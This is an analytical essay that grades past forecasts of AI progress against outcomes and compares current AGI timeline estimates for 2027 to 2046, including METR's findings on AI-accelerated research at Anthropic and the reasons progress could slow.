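A stronger test will come in 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters in a 2022 tournament gave a 1% chance that Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that AGI exists, while experts gave 9%. If he does, their Brier scores, where lower is better, will be 0.98 and 0.83. If he doesn't, both will be almost zero. For now, only earlier milestones can test the forecasters.

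### The task list from 2016

In the first AI Impacts survey, experts estimated when machines would be able to do 32 particular tasks. Grace and colleagues pointed out that the experts expected many of these within ten years, so the outcomes would show how reliable the experts were.

The blogger Scott Alexander graded the list in his 2023 post *Through a Glass Darkly*. He counted six tasks that came earlier than the median forecast and six that came later, though his table seems to contain seven or eight late ones. The median date for writing a high-school history essay was 2023, which he judged exactly right. Transcribing speech and writing simple Python programs came four or five years early. But machines still couldn't beat the best players of the video game Angry Birds, which respondents had expected by 2020, or fold laundry as well as people, which they had expected by 2021.

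The 2022 survey asked new respondents about the same tasks, and their forecasts were far less accurate. Machines managed nine tasks earlier than the median forecast and none later. Respondents had given eight of the nine less than a 10% chance of happening so early. The organisers had kept some tasks that machines could already do, which may have confused respondents. ChatGPT, which came out three months after the survey closed, provides a fairer test. In the opinion of Alexander's judges, it could do five more of the tasks, which respondents had expected to take between four and ten years.

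Alexander suspects that many respondents choose a number of years that sounds right for a moderately difficult task, whatever the current year is. The typical predicted date moved three years later between the two surveys. It would have moved six years if everyone had answered this way, and not at all if everyone had a fixed date in mind. If he is right, the first survey's accuracy was partly luck, because "about six years away" happened to be a better estimate in 2016 than in 2022.

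### A mathematics benchmark that jumped in one day

In August 2021, the Berkeley computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt and his research group started a contest that paid forecasters on the platform Hypermind to predict AI progress on four benchmarks. Forecasters predicted the best score on each at the end of June in 2022, 2023, 2024 and 2025. One benchmark was MATH, a set of problems from mathematics competitions, on which the best model at the time scored 6.9%.

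Steinhardt (2022) reported in *AI forecasting one year in* that the forecasters expected a score of 12.7% on the first of four benchmarks by June 2022, and the actual result was 50.3%. They also underestimated progress on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exams, where they expected 57% and the result was 68%. Results on a video benchmark rose somewhat faster than they expected. Progress was slower than they expected on the fourth benchmark, which tested whether image classifiers could withstand deliberately misleading changes to pictures.

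The MATH result came out on the day of the deadline. Had it come out a day later, the best score at the deadline would have been about 7%, and the same forecast would have been too high. But timing doesn't explain the whole error. Steinhardt had also paid about $2,500 for a forecast of the 2026 score from Samotsvety, a group with a good record. Samotsvety gave only about a 25% chance of a score above 50.3% by 2026, and a model reached 50.3% four years early.

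For the second year, Steinhardt registered his own forecasts. The best MATH score reached 69.6%, slightly below his median forecast, and the MMLU result was somewhat above his median for that benchmark. In *AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023), he ranked the Metaculus crowd and himself first, followed by the AI experts from the 2022 tournament, that tournament's superforecasters, and Hypermind.

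Sarma and colleagues take results like these as a reason to track which kinds of forecaster do best and give them more weight. That is sensible, but this ranking is weak evidence. It covers only two benchmarks, and Steinhardt graded his own forecasts. The tournament hadn't asked about 2023, so he compared its 2024 forecasts with Metaculus users' forecasts for the same year, not with an actual result. Hypermind's software also limited how much uncertainty people could express, which may have made its forecasts look worse.

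### The 2022 tournament and the gold medal

In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, 169 superforecasters and experts made predictions about threats to humanity and tried to change each other's minds. By mid-2025, 38 of its 172 questions had an answer. Four concerned AI capabilities, including when AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025.

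The Forecasting Research Institute reported the probability each group had given to what happened. The Brier scores below treat each one as a yes-or-no forecast:

| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters | Experts' Brier score | Superforecasters' Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gold-medal result at the Olympiad | 8.6% | 2.3% | 0.84 | 0.95 |
| Result on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% | 0.62 | 0.82 |
| Result on MMLU | 25.0% | 7.2% | 0.56 | 0.86 |
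| Result on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% | 0.32 | 0.64 |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% | 0.58 | 0.82 |

Both groups did much worse than they would have by answering 50% each time. But all four results depended on the same advances in language models, so someone who misjudged those advances would have got all four wrong.

Across all 38 questions, which also covered climate technology and weapons, experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate. The experts may have done better on AI because they expect more progress in their own fields, a tendency that would also explain their larger error on hydrogen. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, well above the median forecasts of $4.50 from superforecasters and $3.50 from experts. The experts were also further off on how much carbon dioxide machines would remove from the air.

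Individual forecasters also failed to beat two simple rules across the 38 questions: assume nothing will change, or assume the current trend will continue. The rules did well partly because many questions concerned unlikely events or slow-moving quantities. Assuming no change would have worked very poorly for AI benchmarks. The median of the participants' answers was much more accurate than individual forecasts, but not clearly better than extending the trend.

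### What LEAP's panel expected

Most of the LEAP forecasts that anyone can check so far concern the end of 2026. They are still formally open, but AI systems have already passed several. *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares the panel's forecasts with the results. Benjamin Todd, who co-founded 80,000 Hours, joined the panel in August 2025 and grades his own answers along with everyone else's. He argued in March 2025 that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030, so evidence that most forecasts were too slow supports his earlier argument.

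| Question | Forecast for 2026 | Result so far |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on FrontierMath | Todd 32%, most of the panel lower | 40% at the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| Best score on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark | Experts 14%, Todd 23% | At least 33% |
| Longest 80% time horizon | Experts 3.4 hours, superforecasters 3.5, the public 3, Todd 6 | 3 hours 6 minutes in May 2026 |
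| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters $90 billion | $105 billion by August 2026 |

Todd's figures mostly match the original sources, but some need qualification. He puts the best LiveCodeBench Pro score at 53% by the end of 2025, while the Forecasting Research Institute gives 33% for GPT-5.2. The experts' error looks smaller when counted in problems. A reader of the institute's post pointed out that the hard section had only 15 problems, so 14% is about two problems, 33% is five and 53% is eight. Even so, the experts had not expected a score of 33% until the end of 2030.

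In June 2026, during the forecast period, Epoch AI corrected errors in 42% of FrontierMath's problems, according to its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*. A wrong answer key marks correct solutions as wrong, so the corrections may account for part of the rise from 40% to 94%. But the 40% score came before the corrections and already exceeded what Todd and most of the panel expected to see a year later.

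The time horizon shows how quickly a forecast can become outdated. When the survey opened on 20 April 2026, the longest 80% horizon was 1.5 hours, and all three groups expected it to at least double by the end of the year. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, it had doubled by 8 May, before the survey closed, though Todd says it doubled in April. The experts and superforecasters could still be right if progress stopped until December, but that seems unlikely.

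For revenue, Epoch AI's *An update on AI's most important number* (2026) supports Todd's claim. OpenAI and Anthropic's combined revenue rose from $30 billion a year at the start of 2026 to $105 billion a year by August. Todd had predicted $225 billion for the leading companies by December, which he admits may be too high.

Todd counts three of his five formal forecasts as within the range he gave and two as much too slow. He blames his caution in early 2025, when he couldn't tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would last. He often forecast progress halfway between the old trend and the new one, and the new one continued. Extending the trend would have worked here too, but only from the right starting year.

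### The unsolved problems

AI researchers were furthest off on research mathematics. The 2016 respondents gave a median date of 2066 for proving theorems good enough for a top journal. In the 2023 survey, the median forecast for solving a long-standing problem, such as a Millennium Prize Problem, was 27 years away, or 2050, according to VentureBeat's *Survey says there's a 50% chance AI beats humans at all tasks*. In December 2024 it was about 2054, according to Todd. The researchers pushed back this date, for one of the hardest tasks, in the same period that they moved their date for HLMI, which covers every task, five years earlier.

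If either the Navier–Stokes solution or the Riemann proof counts, the December 2024 median was about 28 years too late. LEAP's experts did better, giving a 60% chance that a Millennium problem would be solved by 2040, though their question also counted solutions reached with substantial help from AI. Their Brier score is 0.16, but this doesn't reflect that the event came 14 years before the deadline, so they were probably more surprised than the score suggests. Todd had given a 7% chance by December 2027, which scores 0.86. He calls that forecast "woefully off".

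He explains that he expected a gap between difficult problems with known answers and problems that need a new insight. Many sceptics expected the same gap. The proofs suggest that the gap was smaller than they thought, at least in mathematics.

### Company leaders and sceptics

Public figures rarely attach probabilities to their predictions, so nobody can calculate Brier scores for those predictions. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) grades 11 well-known predictions as hits or misses. Of the five it had settled by September, four were misses. But it chooses the "loudest" predictions, which are probably not typical, and its verdicts don't distinguish a prediction that comes true a few months late from one that never does.

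Elon Musk's prediction that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025 was false. A system smarter than any human at everything should have been able to do any pharmacist's desk work, and no system could. AI may still reach that level, but it did not do so by the date he gave.

Dario Amodei's prediction that AI would write 90% of code by 2025 is harder to grade because he didn't specify whose code. The site counts it as a miss, which seems right for the software industry as a whole, but the prediction could come true at one company years before it does at another, such as a bank. It is probably best described as late, since the share of code that AI writes has kept rising.

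The site counts Sam Altman's prediction that AI agents would "join the workforce" in 2025 as a miss, but the prediction is close to untestable. He wrote only that this "may" happen, and gave no number of agents or amount of work. Someone could call it true because a few firms used agents, or false because most offices had none.

Todd judges company leaders' predictions much more favourably. He thinks anyone who assumed that their six-month predictions would take between six and 18 months would have done "pretty well". This means that some things took three times as long as predicted. If the same factor applied to a prediction of AGI in five years, AGI could take 15. Murphy and colleagues note that nearly all of LEAP's forecasts fall far short of the leaders' warnings about imminent superintelligence. So far, outcomes have mostly been between LEAP's forecasts and the leaders' predictions.

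In 2016, Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said it was "completely obvious" that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years, and that people should stop training them. His advice was wrong. The number of American radiologists grew 17%, from 30,723 in 2014 to 36,024 in 2023, and there is still a shortage. But headcount doesn't measure whether deep learning reads scans more accurately than radiologists do, so it can't settle his claim about performance. Radiologists also do more than read scans, so software that read them better might not reduce the need for radiologists.

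*AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, is easier to check because it describes events month by month. In it, AI systems take over AI research, and capabilities then grow explosively. Todd reports that the AI Futures Project itself estimates that events have moved 70% to 90% as fast as in the scenario, so this is not an independent assessment. At that pace, an event the scenario placed 24 months after publication would happen after 27 to 34 months. However, one of its revenue figures was too low. The scenario has the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning around $65 billion.

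*AI 2027* also describes the course its authors thought most likely, which is not their median forecast. If someone gives a 30% chance to 2027, 20% to 2028, 10% to 2029 and 40% to later years, the most likely year is 2027, but the median is 2028. Events that run somewhat slower than the scenario may therefore match its authors' median forecast. The scenario's most important claim, about explosive growth, is still untested.

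The sceptics have a mixed record too. In July 2025, Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few people to predict the advances in mathematics. Marcus called the forecast "pure fantasy", according to Todd, but much of it came true within 15 months. Marcus's dismissal was therefore wrong by the same standard that makes Musk's prediction false.

LeCun's prediction that human-level AI is about a decade away is still open. His view that language models are a dead end has no deadline, so no result can refute it unless he agrees in advance which systems would count. Sceptics who say every January that AGI won't arrive that year have been right so far, but anyone could have made the same forecast without any knowledge of AI, by assuming that nothing would change.

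### Benchmarks and effects on the economy

Most of these results suggest that AI does better on tests than forecasters expect, but changes jobs and output no faster than they expect. A survey by the website AI Digest allows a fairer check, because its questions all had a deadline at the end of 2025. Its 421 respondents came mainly from the site's newsletter and social media. Half of them expected HLMI by 2030. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares their median forecasts with the results:

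| Question | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, open-ended machine-learning problems (experts score 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, programming problems | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, cybersecurity tasks | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, simple tasks on a computer | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
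| Americans who name technology as the country's biggest problem | 2% | 0.6% |

On the benchmarks, these forecasters were too low twice, too high once and almost exactly right twice, so not all forecasters underestimate AI. LEAP's members answered about FrontierMath later in the year than the AI Digest group, yet most of them expected a lower score by the end of 2026 than that group expected by the end of 2025. By contrast, an early median from 15 users in Metaculus' *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath by December 31st 2025?* (2024) was 65.7%, well above the result.

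Revenue is the main exception to the idea that AI's effects in the world lag behind its capabilities. Even these unusually optimistic forecasters expected only about half the revenue that the companies earned. Many assumed it would double or triple in a year, and it grew almost fivefold. But revenue measures what customers pay for AI, not what they gain from it. A hospital could pay for a prescription-checking system for a year before its pharmacy filled any more prescriptions.

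Forecasts about the wider economy have held up better, mainly because people expected little. Most forecasters thought there would be no large effects on total output or employment by now, and Todd agrees that there haven't been any. The use of AI at work grew a little faster than most of the panel expected, reaching 5.7% of work tasks at the end of 2025 instead of 4%. Someone looking only at benchmark scores might have predicted larger economic effects.

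An earlier analysis from Open Philanthropy found a similar division in a Metaculus contest with prize money. Forecasters underestimated progress on benchmarks but overestimated growth in computing power, research publications and, to a lesser extent, economic measures. The author warned that nobody had thoroughly checked the results.

### Whether measurable tasks exaggerate the error

Organisers of forecasting tournaments need questions with clear answers, and this may make forecasters look worse than they are. *The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap* (2024) points out that these well-defined questions don't reflect how messy real situations are. AI poses a further problem because the tasks that are easiest to score are also the easiest to use for reinforcement learning. RE-Bench was designed to track the automation of AI research, but Epoch AI notes that its tasks give quick, clear feedback,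 which real research seldom provides.

The scale of a benchmark can also magnify errors. Scores often rise slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again as they approach 100%. Suppose the odds of solving a problem, $s/(1-s)$ for a score of $s$, double every $d$ months. After $t$ months the odds are

$$\frac{s_t}{1-s_t} = \frac{s_0}{1-s_0}\times 2^{t/d}$$

A model that starts at 20% with $d = 3$ reaches 80% in a year. A forecaster who thought $d$ was 6 would predict 50% and be wrong by 30 points. The same mistake about $d$ would produce an error of only 10 points if the model started at 1%, and 2 points if it started at 90%. Comparing the predicted date of a result with the actual date avoids this dependence on the starting score. It also makes the errors on LiveCodeBench Pro and the unsolved problems look worse, since those results came years early.

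Checking forecasts before their deadline also distorts the results. A record score can only rise, so a December forecast that was too low is proven wrong as soon as a model passes it, while one that was too high can't be proven wrong until December. Anyone who reviews such forecasts in October, as Todd did, will find more that were too low than too high, even if the final errors turn out to be balanced. The AI Digest survey avoids this problem because its deadline had passed, and its benchmark errors were more balanced. But its respondents also expected faster progress than LEAP's did, so either the timing of the check or their expectations could explain the difference.

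These problems explain only part of the underestimation. Forecasters also underestimated progress on unsolved problems in mathematics, which were not a benchmark designed to be easy to score, and revenue, which isn't a test score. Progress in making image classifiers resist misleading pictures was slower than forecast, even though this resistance was just as measurable as performance on MATH.

So far there is no sign that people who forecast benchmarks well are also better at predicting when AGI will arrive. In the AI Digest survey, people who expected HLMI by 2030 were about as accurate as those who expected it later. In the 2022 tournament, accuracy on the first 38 questions was almost unrelated to how dangerous people thought AI would be. Two forecasters can agree on next year's scores and still disagree by decades about AGI, because one sees the benchmarks as steps towards it and the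 other thinks they leave out most of what a job requires.

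## What the forecasts say about 2027 to 2046

Current forecasts give a 50% chance of reaching their chosen milestones by dates ranging from 2027 to 2098. The earliest dates come from the AI Futures Project's *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), which forecasts two milestones. The earlier is a superhuman AI researcher, roughly the point at which a company would rather use AI alone for its research than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. The later is AI that can do all white-collar work.

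| Who answered, and when | What has to exist | 25% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers (AI Impacts), December 2024 | HLMI, for every task | – | 2042 | – |
| The same survey | FAOL, for every occupation | – | 2098 | – |
| LEAP experts, April–May 2026 | AGI in non-physical work, if it arrives before 2100 | 2039 | 2050 | 2065 |
| The same experts | The same AGI, allowing for a 20% chance that it doesn't arrive before 2100 | about 2042 | 2057 or 2058 | after 2065 |
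| LEAP superforecasters, April–May 2026 | AGI in non-physical work, if it arrives before 2100 | – | 2047 | – |
| Metaculus users, February 2026 | AGI under four conditions, one involving robotics | – | 2033 | – |
| 59 attendees of the Summit on Existential Security, February 2026 | Machines able to do over 90% of the jobs of 2025 better and more cheaply | 2030 | 2033 | – |
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher, if nobody deliberately slows down | – | 2027 | – |
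| The same group | AI that can do all white-collar work, on the same condition | – | around the end of 2027 | – |

The last date is approximate, because the group puts the chance of reaching that milestone before 2028 at 35% to 65%.

The LEAP experts' AGI is similar enough to the AI Futures Project's second milestone to compare the two. Neither requires physical work, but the milestone is harder to reach because AI must beat top experts at virtually all tasks. Yet Lifland and colleagues expect it more than 20 years sooner, so the two groups do disagree. Some of the gap may arise because LEAP's experts answered six months earlier, had to allow for regulation and pauses, and were forecasting an AGI that has a cost limit and needs a panel's agreement.

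The Summit question uses nearly the same test as FAOL, but for over 90% of jobs instead of all of them. Automating the last tenth could take decades, though probably not the whole 65 years between the two dates. The choice of respondents also matters, because the Summit brings together leaders in AI safety and existential risk, and people who think AGI is remote have less reason to work in those fields. All 59 respondents gave a date between 2027 and 2045 for a 50% chance.

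AI Impacts' respondents gave an earlier date for HLMI than LEAP's experts gave for AGI, even though only HLMI includes physical work. The AI Impacts respondents may be more optimistic, or they may have read "every task" loosely. The Metaculus date is hard to compare with the others because its question has an unusual mix of conditions. The superhuman AI researcher has to master only one profession.

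Forecasters often revise these dates. FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* tracks named forecasters, most of whom moved their dates earlier between 2023 and 2025. Several moved them later during 2025, and everyone who revised between January and April 2026 moved them earlier again. The AI Futures Project revised its dates in the same way. Its December 2025 model gave May 2031 for AI that writes software almost unaided and July 2034 for superintelligence, according to 一色's *AGIは2031年、ASIは2034年に来る？*.

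Such reversals are not necessarily mistakes, since new evidence can point either way. But a consistent forecaster should never be able to predict the direction of her next revision. If $P_t$ is her probability today, it should equal the average of the probabilities she might hold tomorrow:

$$P_t = \mathbb{E}[P_{t+1}]$$

If she expects the next model to bring her date forward, she should bring it forward now.

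### Extending a trend

Some forecasts extend a measured trend instead of relying on opinion. If a time horizon of $H$ hours doubles every $d$ months, after $t$ months it becomes

$$H\cdot 2^{t/d}$$

A working month is about 167 hours. Growing from 16 hours to 167 takes 3.4 doublings ($\log_2(167/16)$), which is about 14 months if each doubling takes four months and 24 months if it takes seven. Growing from 16 hours to a working year of 2,000 hours takes about seven doublings, or 28 and 49 months at the same two rates.

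The slower pace, one doubling every seven months, matches the average from 2019 to early 2025, but growth has been faster since. Understanding AI gives horizons of 4 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, or one doubling every 4.7 months. From there, models would reach a horizon of one working month in about May 2027 if the horizon doubled every four months, or in spring 2028 if it doubled every seven.

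The calculation assumes that the doubling time stays constant, although it has already changed. It also assumes that the tested tasks represent other work. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the tasks are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and each is self-contained, with a result that a computer can check. A pharmacist's month consists of hundreds of short tasks rather than one 167-hour task, and a growing knowledge of the ward connects them. A time horizon doesn't measure that knowledge.

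METR warns that estimates above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. To find the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, METR needs tasks long enough for the model to fail about half of them. When a model completes nearly all the tasks, the estimate depends on a few very long ones and on the assumed shape of the curve. A projection that starts at 16 hours therefore starts at the limit of what METR can measure reliably.

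Many jobs also require far more than 50% reliability. On METR's curve with a slope of $b=1$, a model succeeds 99% of the time only on tasks up to 1/99 as long as its 50% horizon. To complete month-long tasks that reliably, it would need a 50% horizon of about 16,500 hours. Reaching that from 16 hours takes ten doublings instead of 3.4, which would take 40 months at the faster pace and 70 at the slower. Counted from spring 2026, the projected date for month-long tasks moves from 2027 or 2028 to between 2029 and 2032.

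In May 2025, Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* argued that the trend reveals little about AGI, except as evidence against the most aggressive forecasts. The trend still reveals little about AGI, because the tasks are so unlike most jobs, but it is now much weaker evidence against those forecasts. The trend at the time put month-long tasks in about 2029, and the recent one puts them in 2027.

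### What METR found at Anthropic

METR's report of 5 November 2026 provides the main new evidence for early dates. Its researchers worked with Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October and held about 15 interviews. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by thezvi, quotes their account of what they saw, which included scores for unreleased models, figures on computing, staff numbers and code. RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop better AI systems.

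Anthropic combines many benchmark scores into one index. According to 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), the index rose by about 15 points a year before October 2025 and about 29 points a year afterwards. METR estimates that the later rate was 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. When METR changed its assumptions about how hard the test questions are, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, but would not be surprised if the true ratio were 1.3 or 3.

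According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR also said the index might exaggerate the change because the tests cover tasks that are easy to check and growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. Part of the increase also comes from models that outsiders cannot use. Anthropic's own estimate was 1.7 before METR included the newest of these models.

METR's 80% figure for AI's share of the speed-up is a guess. Anthropic's employees made far bolder claims in informal polls, where users of the most capable internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as normal, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR gave these answers little weight. In a review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) had already criticised a staff survey for its sample size, coarse questions and framing.

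Even accurate answers would not mean that the whole company works 12 times as fast. If AI speeds up a share $a$ of the work by a factor $s$ and leaves the rest unchanged, the overall speed-up is

$$\frac{1}{(1-a)+a/s}$$

With $s=12$ and $a=0.45$, the result is 1.7. Even if AI did that 45% instantly, the company would work only 1.8 times as fast, because the remaining 55% would take people as long as before.

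Outsiders can check very little of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative from the roughly 100 pages METR wrote. The redacted material includes METR's grounds for claiming that faster growth in training computation did not cause the speed-up. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a statement reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He argued that the details were commercially sensitive and might give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster, but accepted that removing them made METR's work harder to check.

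Mother Jones quotes a sceptic who thinks the report "is missing too much", and describes critics' concern that METR depends on Anthropic's cooperation. Anthropic offered one of METR's co-authors a job during the project, which the co-author declined. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports that METR takes no payment from AI companies, though they give it access to their models. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that a newer agreement allows six METR employees to publish assessments of Anthropic without its prior approval and with only limited redactions.

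The complaint about redactions is justified even if Anthropic had good reasons for them. The hidden evidence may well support METR, but readers have to take the 80% largely on trust. Later in November, OpenAI published fuller figures on its own research, which showed only a small increase in pace on a similar measure, according to Mother Jones. The companies may really differ, or one of the indexes may be misleading. Either way, a doubling at Anthropic doesn't show that the whole field has sped up.

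### How the AI Futures Project arrives at 2027

The AI Futures Project simulates a feedback loop in which AI speeds up coding and the choice of experiments, which leads to better AI. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, also described a version that a reader can work out by hand. Let $u$ be the factor by which AI speeds up coding at the leading companies, and suppose that $u-1$ doubles every $d$ months. If the current factor is $u_0$ and companies could replace all their programmers at $u^*$, the wait in months is

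$$d\,\log_2\frac{u^*-1}{u_0-1}$$

Kokotajlo estimated a current factor of 2, a doubling time of five months and a final factor of 20, which together give a wait of 21 months, until about May 2028. If the current factor were 1.2, at the top of a range METR had measured, the wait would be 33 months. If the current factor were 2 but the doubling time were ten months, the wait would be 42 months.

His doubling time relies partly on Anthropic's staff surveys, in which the reported factor rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. He accepts that employees probably exaggerate, but if they always overstate $u-1$ by the same proportion, the exaggeration doesn't affect the growth rate. His argument fails only if they exaggerate more over time, as they might when enthusiasm for a new model spreads through a company.

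In November, Lifland and colleagues used METR's estimates instead. If AI causes 80% of the additional pace, it makes progress about 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be ($1 + 0.8 \times 0.9$). That is five months ahead of the schedule in their scenario *AI 2027*. Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of the model had given a speed-up that large less than a 4% chance by November. They then estimated the arrival of a superhuman AI researcher in several ways:

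| Method | Date |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in AI's "research taste", its skill at choosing what to try | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the growth in staff's self-reported speed-up | mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how far AI has automated its research tasks | late 2027 |
| Extend the rising amount of speed-up per point on a capability index | July or December 2027 |
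| Run the full model and keep only simulations that match a speed-up of 1.7 | February 2027 |

This agreement is less impressive than it looks, because the methods draw heavily on data from one company. The full model has a further weakness, since discarding every simulation that misses 1.7 treats METR's uncertain estimate as exact. Suppose METR would report a figure this high half the time if the true speed-up were that large, and 10% of the time if it were smaller. Starting from Kokotajlo's 4%, the chance that it really is that large becomes

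$$\frac{0.04\times0.5}{0.04\times0.5+0.96\times0.1}\approx 17\%$$

A starting chance of 20% would give 56%. The case for 2027 therefore depends on distrusting the August model as well as believing METR. Lifland and colleagues think their model was wrong, but they haven't settled on a reason.

They had recently faced the opposite criticism. A critic pointed out in Second Thoughts that, in an earlier grading of *AI 2027* by its own authors, the speed-up of research was only 17% of what the scenario had predicted for that point. If METR had reported a total speed-up of 1.3, at the low end of its range, AI's contribution would have been only about 1.24, which would hardly have justified moving the date to 2027.

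*Quickly, There's No Time*, by thezvi, reports that Lifland's median for a superhuman AI researcher moved from about 2030 to 2027. thezvi finds the evidence unsurprising and still gives 2027 somewhat less than a 50% chance. Without a deliberate slowdown, he would be surprised, but not shocked, to see nothing close to this milestone by the end of 2028.

### Why progress could slow

Developers have increased the computation in their largest training runs roughly fourfold each year. If hardware provides 40% more computation per dollar each year, spending has to grow 2.9-fold annually to sustain that pace. At that rate, if the largest run costs $1 billion in one year, the largest run five years later would cost $190 billion. Few investors could pay for that unless revenue grew at a similar pace.

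Power stations and chip factories take years to build, whatever the budget. Isshiki (一色) lists electricity, data centres and semiconductors among the constraints behind the later dates that the AI Futures Project gave in December 2025. In 2024, Epoch AI judged electricity to be the tightest limit but thought it would still allow a training run with 10,000 times GPT-4's computation by 2030. If so, these constraints are more likely to slow progress in the 2030s than before 2030.

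Data may run short sooner. The AI100 panel already sees a shortage of new high-quality text. Developers can generate practice problems when a program can check the answers, but this is much harder for questions such as what a pharmacist should advise an unusual patient. In August, Lifland thought that modelling data separately would make his forecast dates somewhat later.

In 2025 the philosopher Toby Ord estimated from OpenAI's published charts that reinforcement learning needs about 10,000 times more computation to match the gain from 100 times more computation at answer time. Early increases were affordable because reinforcement learning was a small part of training. Multiplying it by ten adds 9% to the cost of training when it accounts for 1% of the total, but makes training 5.5 times as expensive when it accounts for half. Ord therefore expects more of the gains to come from longer computation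 at answer time, which users pay for on every task.

METR's findings weaken this argument but don't refute it. Faster growth in computation did not cause Anthropic's speed-up, but ordinary growth may still account for much of the progress. Suppose this ordinary growth contributed 7.5 of the original 15 index points a year and contributes the same amount to the current 29. If it stopped, 21.5 points a year would remain, more than the old total. But researchers also need computation to test their ideas, so the remaining progress would probably slow too. METR saw no sign of a serious bottleneck in the next 12 months, though it isn't confident and changed its opinion several times during the project.

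The feedback from AI to AI research may also be too weak for an explosion. Suppose the first doubling of AI's capability takes a year, and each later one takes $f$ times as long as the one before. The time for $n$ doublings is then

$$\frac{1-f^n}{1-f}\ \text{years}$$

With $f=0.7$, ten doublings take just over three years. If new ideas become harder to find and $f$ is 1.1, the same ten doublings take 16 years. AI can make research much faster in both cases, so a speed-up of 1.7 doesn't show which one applies. Lifland and colleagues cite a simple model by Tom Davidson that predicts superintelligence in about a year, but only if software improvements alone can keep accelerating progress.

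Slow adoption wouldn't delay the dates in the table that depend only on what machines can do, but it would delay the consequences. A hospital, for example, has to test a pharmacy system, connect it to its records and decide who is liable for mistakes before using it.

Governments or companies could also stop progress on purpose. Amodei called for a slower pace in September, and OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, according to The Indian Express. Nvidia's Jensen Huang and President Trump did not. The AI Futures Project's dates don't account for a deliberate slowdown, so readers have to adjust for one. For example, if a superhuman AI researcher has a 60% chance of arriving in 2027 without a slowdown, and there is a 40% chance of a slowdown long enough to prevent it, the overall chance is 36%.

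### Expectations for 2030, 2036 and 2046

The AI Futures Project expects that by 2030, if nobody intervenes, AI will be able to do all of a hospital pharmacist's desk work and every other white-collar job. Only 22% of the Summit's respondents thought their version of AGI had at least even odds of arriving by then. LEAP's median expert thinks AGI will probably still be decades away.

The groups are furthest apart on 2036. Metaculus users think AGI will probably exist by then, and 73% of the Summit's respondents gave it at least even odds by 2035. LEAP's figures imply less than a 20% chance by 2036. In the AI Futures Project's view, AIs doing research would by then have had years to improve their successors and design robots, so physical jobs such as preparing infusions could be automated too.

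All of the Summit's respondents give AGI at least a 50% chance of arriving by 2046. AI Impacts' respondents put HLMI slightly above 50% by then, while interpolating between LEAP's dates gives about 33%. Full automation of labour remains unlikely on the survey's figures. A cautious forecaster can therefore expect hospitals in 2046 to use AI for most prescriptions but still employ pharmacists.

Whether current approaches suffice matters much more for the first of these dates than for the last. Suppose that if they do, the chance of AGI is 60% by the end of 2030, 85% by 2036 and 95% by 2046. If they don't, suppose that important ideas arrive on average once every seven years, counting from the end of 2026, and that developers need three years to turn the last missing idea into a working system. These are illustrative figures, and they give the following chances of AGI:

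| | By 2030 | By 2036 | By 2046 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current approaches suffice | 60% | 85% | 95% |
| One idea is missing | 13% | 63% | 91% |
| Two ideas are missing | 1% | 26% | 70% |

A forecaster who is sure that one idea is missing should be far more sceptical about 2030 than someone who thinks nothing is missing, but only slightly more sceptical about 2046. To justify a chance as low as 33% by 2046, she would need to believe that several ideas are missing, that new ideas arrive more slowly, or that something else will hold AI back.

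The AI Futures Project's argument can hold even if current approaches fall short of AGI, provided that these approaches can automate the search for what is missing. If one important idea is missing and AI made such ideas arrive three times as often, the chance of AGI by 2030 would rise from 13% to 35%, and the chance by 2036 from 63% to 95%. So far, however, AI agents have been better at engineering than at the parts of research that need judgement.
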